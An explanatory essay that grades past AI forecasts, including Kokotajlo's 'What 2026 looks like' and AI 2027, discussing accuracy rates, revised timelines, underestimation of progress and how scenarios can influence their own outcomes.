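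Graders can limit their own discretion by writing down their rules in advance. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, states what evidence would change each of its verdicts. Two years after the essay, it rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

### How did *What 2026 looks like* do?

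The grading of Kokotajlo's story covers 35 claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns contain an adding mistake, corrected here.)

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend to go on). All the wrong claims scored 3 or higher, so the errors came from bold predictions. One of the most impressive correct predictions was the size of the largest training run of 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society.

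This grading was one person's judgement after about an hour's work, and others might have graded differently. The grader praised the claim that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024, but Kokotajlo's interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, listed it among the failures because companies did train some bigger models.

In that interview, Kokotajlo reviewed the later years as well. AI assistants did arrive around 2026, as the story had said, but developers built them by training models on mathematics, coding and web research rather than on games such as Diplomacy. A reader who correctly doubted the Diplomacy step could therefore have wrongly rejected the prediction about assistants. The story also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political worlds, which Kokotajlo thinks was probably wrong. He had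 been too optimistic about new chip factories and slightly too cautious about how many people would use chatbots.

### How has *AI 2027* done so far?

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace implied by the story's numerical claims. If a company takes eight months to reach a revenue that it reaches in six months in the story, progress on that measure is at 75% of the story's pace. In February 2026, the overall figure was about 65%.

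That figure depends on how the group combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it thought less important than what AI could do. The group was grading its own story, so it is reassuring that it chose the method that made the story look less accurate.

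The group also used the figure to adjust its dates. The story puts the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the leap would start about 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

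The individual results were mixed. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI on real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. In the story, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group thought the real lead was two months at most.

Task length was harder to grade because the group had published an incorrect graph. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace on a correct one. The amount by which AI speeds up research is also hard to grade, because no one can observe it directly. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one author explained that a low grade on this measure mostly reflected a revised estimate of how large the speed-up had been in April 2025.

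More data then raised the overall estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the February grading, put it at about 75% in July, and the group settled on 70% to 90% in August. In its August review, the group also found a clear miss in the story's chapter on mid-2026, where the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes them a high priority. The group saw no sign of this, though it says it has no experts on China. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the security level of the story's leading company.

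*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outsider's count, has similar results. In April it rated 14 of 53 claims as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", and nine were too early to test. The tracker reports that 51% are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the last two groups would raise this to 87%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which claims it includes.

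According to the tracker, most of the story's claims about AI's abilities were behind schedule, while some about security were ahead of it. For example, a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before its counterpart in the story did. A government that had relaxed because AI was progressing at 65% of the story's pace would have been unprepared for that discovery.

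### The changing dates

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts during 2025 and shortened them in 2026. Its updates cover several milestones, so readers have to compare forecasts for the same milestone. One milestone, the "automated coder", is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers to do so.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
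| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors expect it in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The authors give a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

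The April change, announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was more gradual than the one in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

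This was a serious failure for a model less than three months old. The group called METR's estimate its biggest reason for changing its forecasts, and it could not determine why the model had been wrong. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the group warned that its quickly published work might contain errors. A smaller speed-up would suggest that the August model was more accurate than it seemed and that the November dates were hasty.

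Forecasters should revise when evidence changes, but a grader has to score each version over the period when it was the current forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster could keep revising until the event was obvious and receive full marks. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, the original story's timing will have been more accurate than that of the revised forecasts that predicted a later date.

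### Have other forecasts been too slow?

The UK government's 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so nobody can fully check them yet. One of the five, "AI Disappoints", already looks wrong about technology. It describes the most advanced systems in 2030 as only just moving beyond the generative AI of the early 2020s. The Government Office for Science says that, as of 2026, AI operates with high autonomy and surpasses experts in some fields. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which automation causes a public backlash, is harder to judge. According to Todd, AI had not had large effects on employment by October 2026, but four years remain.

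One failed scenario out of five is acceptable because the set was meant to cover a range, but the low end of that range was too low. Officials who used "AI Disappoints" to test whether a plan could cope with slow progress were relying on a scenario that was out of date within three years. The Office's 2026 set raised the low end.

Todd, a writer on AI and member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost all underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most and AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

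For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted faster progress than most but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year earlier and 94% by September.

This finding is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several concern benchmarks on which AI improved unusually fast. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may also prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey about 2025 in which most of the median benchmark forecasts were close to the results. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters were too optimistic,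 expecting 88% when the result was 81%. It would therefore be a mistake to bring every AI forecast forward by a year. Recent forecasts of technical ability and revenue have been too slow more often than too fast, but forecasts about the wider economy have not shown the same error.

### What does a good start say about the ending?

A correct prediction supports a story only if people with other views expected something different. Suppose a reader gives the general picture in *AI 2027* a 20% chance of being right. A certain event has an 80% chance of happening if the picture is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the reader should raise the 20% to about 33%:

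(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

If the event were 95% likely in both cases, the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. The two endings of *AI 2027* describe the same events until late 2027, so the predictions graded so far can't show whether people survive.

Forecasts over decades have a mixed record. In 2024 Philip Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which would change their borders. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The last steps of *AI 2027*, in which AI does decades of research in a few months, involve much faster change.

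Kokotajlo told Collier that the success of his 2021 story should raise people's trust in *AI 2027* somewhat, but not without limit. The older story covered the move from text predictors to chatbots to agents. The newer one covers fewer years but adds huge teams of agents, systems that keep learning as they work, new designs and an intelligence explosion. There is also a selection effect, since people are more likely to return to a five-year-old story that proved accurate than to one that didn't.

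### When readers change the outcome

People may act on a scenario after reading it, so later events are not always a fair test of the writer's foresight. A warning about an AI takeover could persuade governments to slow development, which would prevent the disaster and make the scenario look wrong. Conversely, a minister who reads that China will steal American models and race ahead may decide to race first, helping to bring about the race that the scenario described.

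Showing that such stories reach influential people is easier than showing that they change what those people do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo to its policy team a year after he published the 2021 story. The AI Futures Project reports that he testified to the US Senate's subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. Neither event shows that a company or government changed its plans because of a scenario.

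AI systems might be influenced too. Kokotajlo told Collier that people post their strangest chatbot conversations online, where the text can become training data for later models. Published stories about how AI will behave could influence models in a similar way, though nobody in the interview estimated by how much.

Forecasters can partly protect their record by stating how they assume people will respond. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If governments impose a long pause, a grader should therefore set the forecasts aside instead of counting them as wrong. But a forecaster who was mistaken could use any minor regulation as an excuse. The group could prevent this by stating now what would count as a slowdown, such as a law that stops all training runs above a certain size for at least six months.
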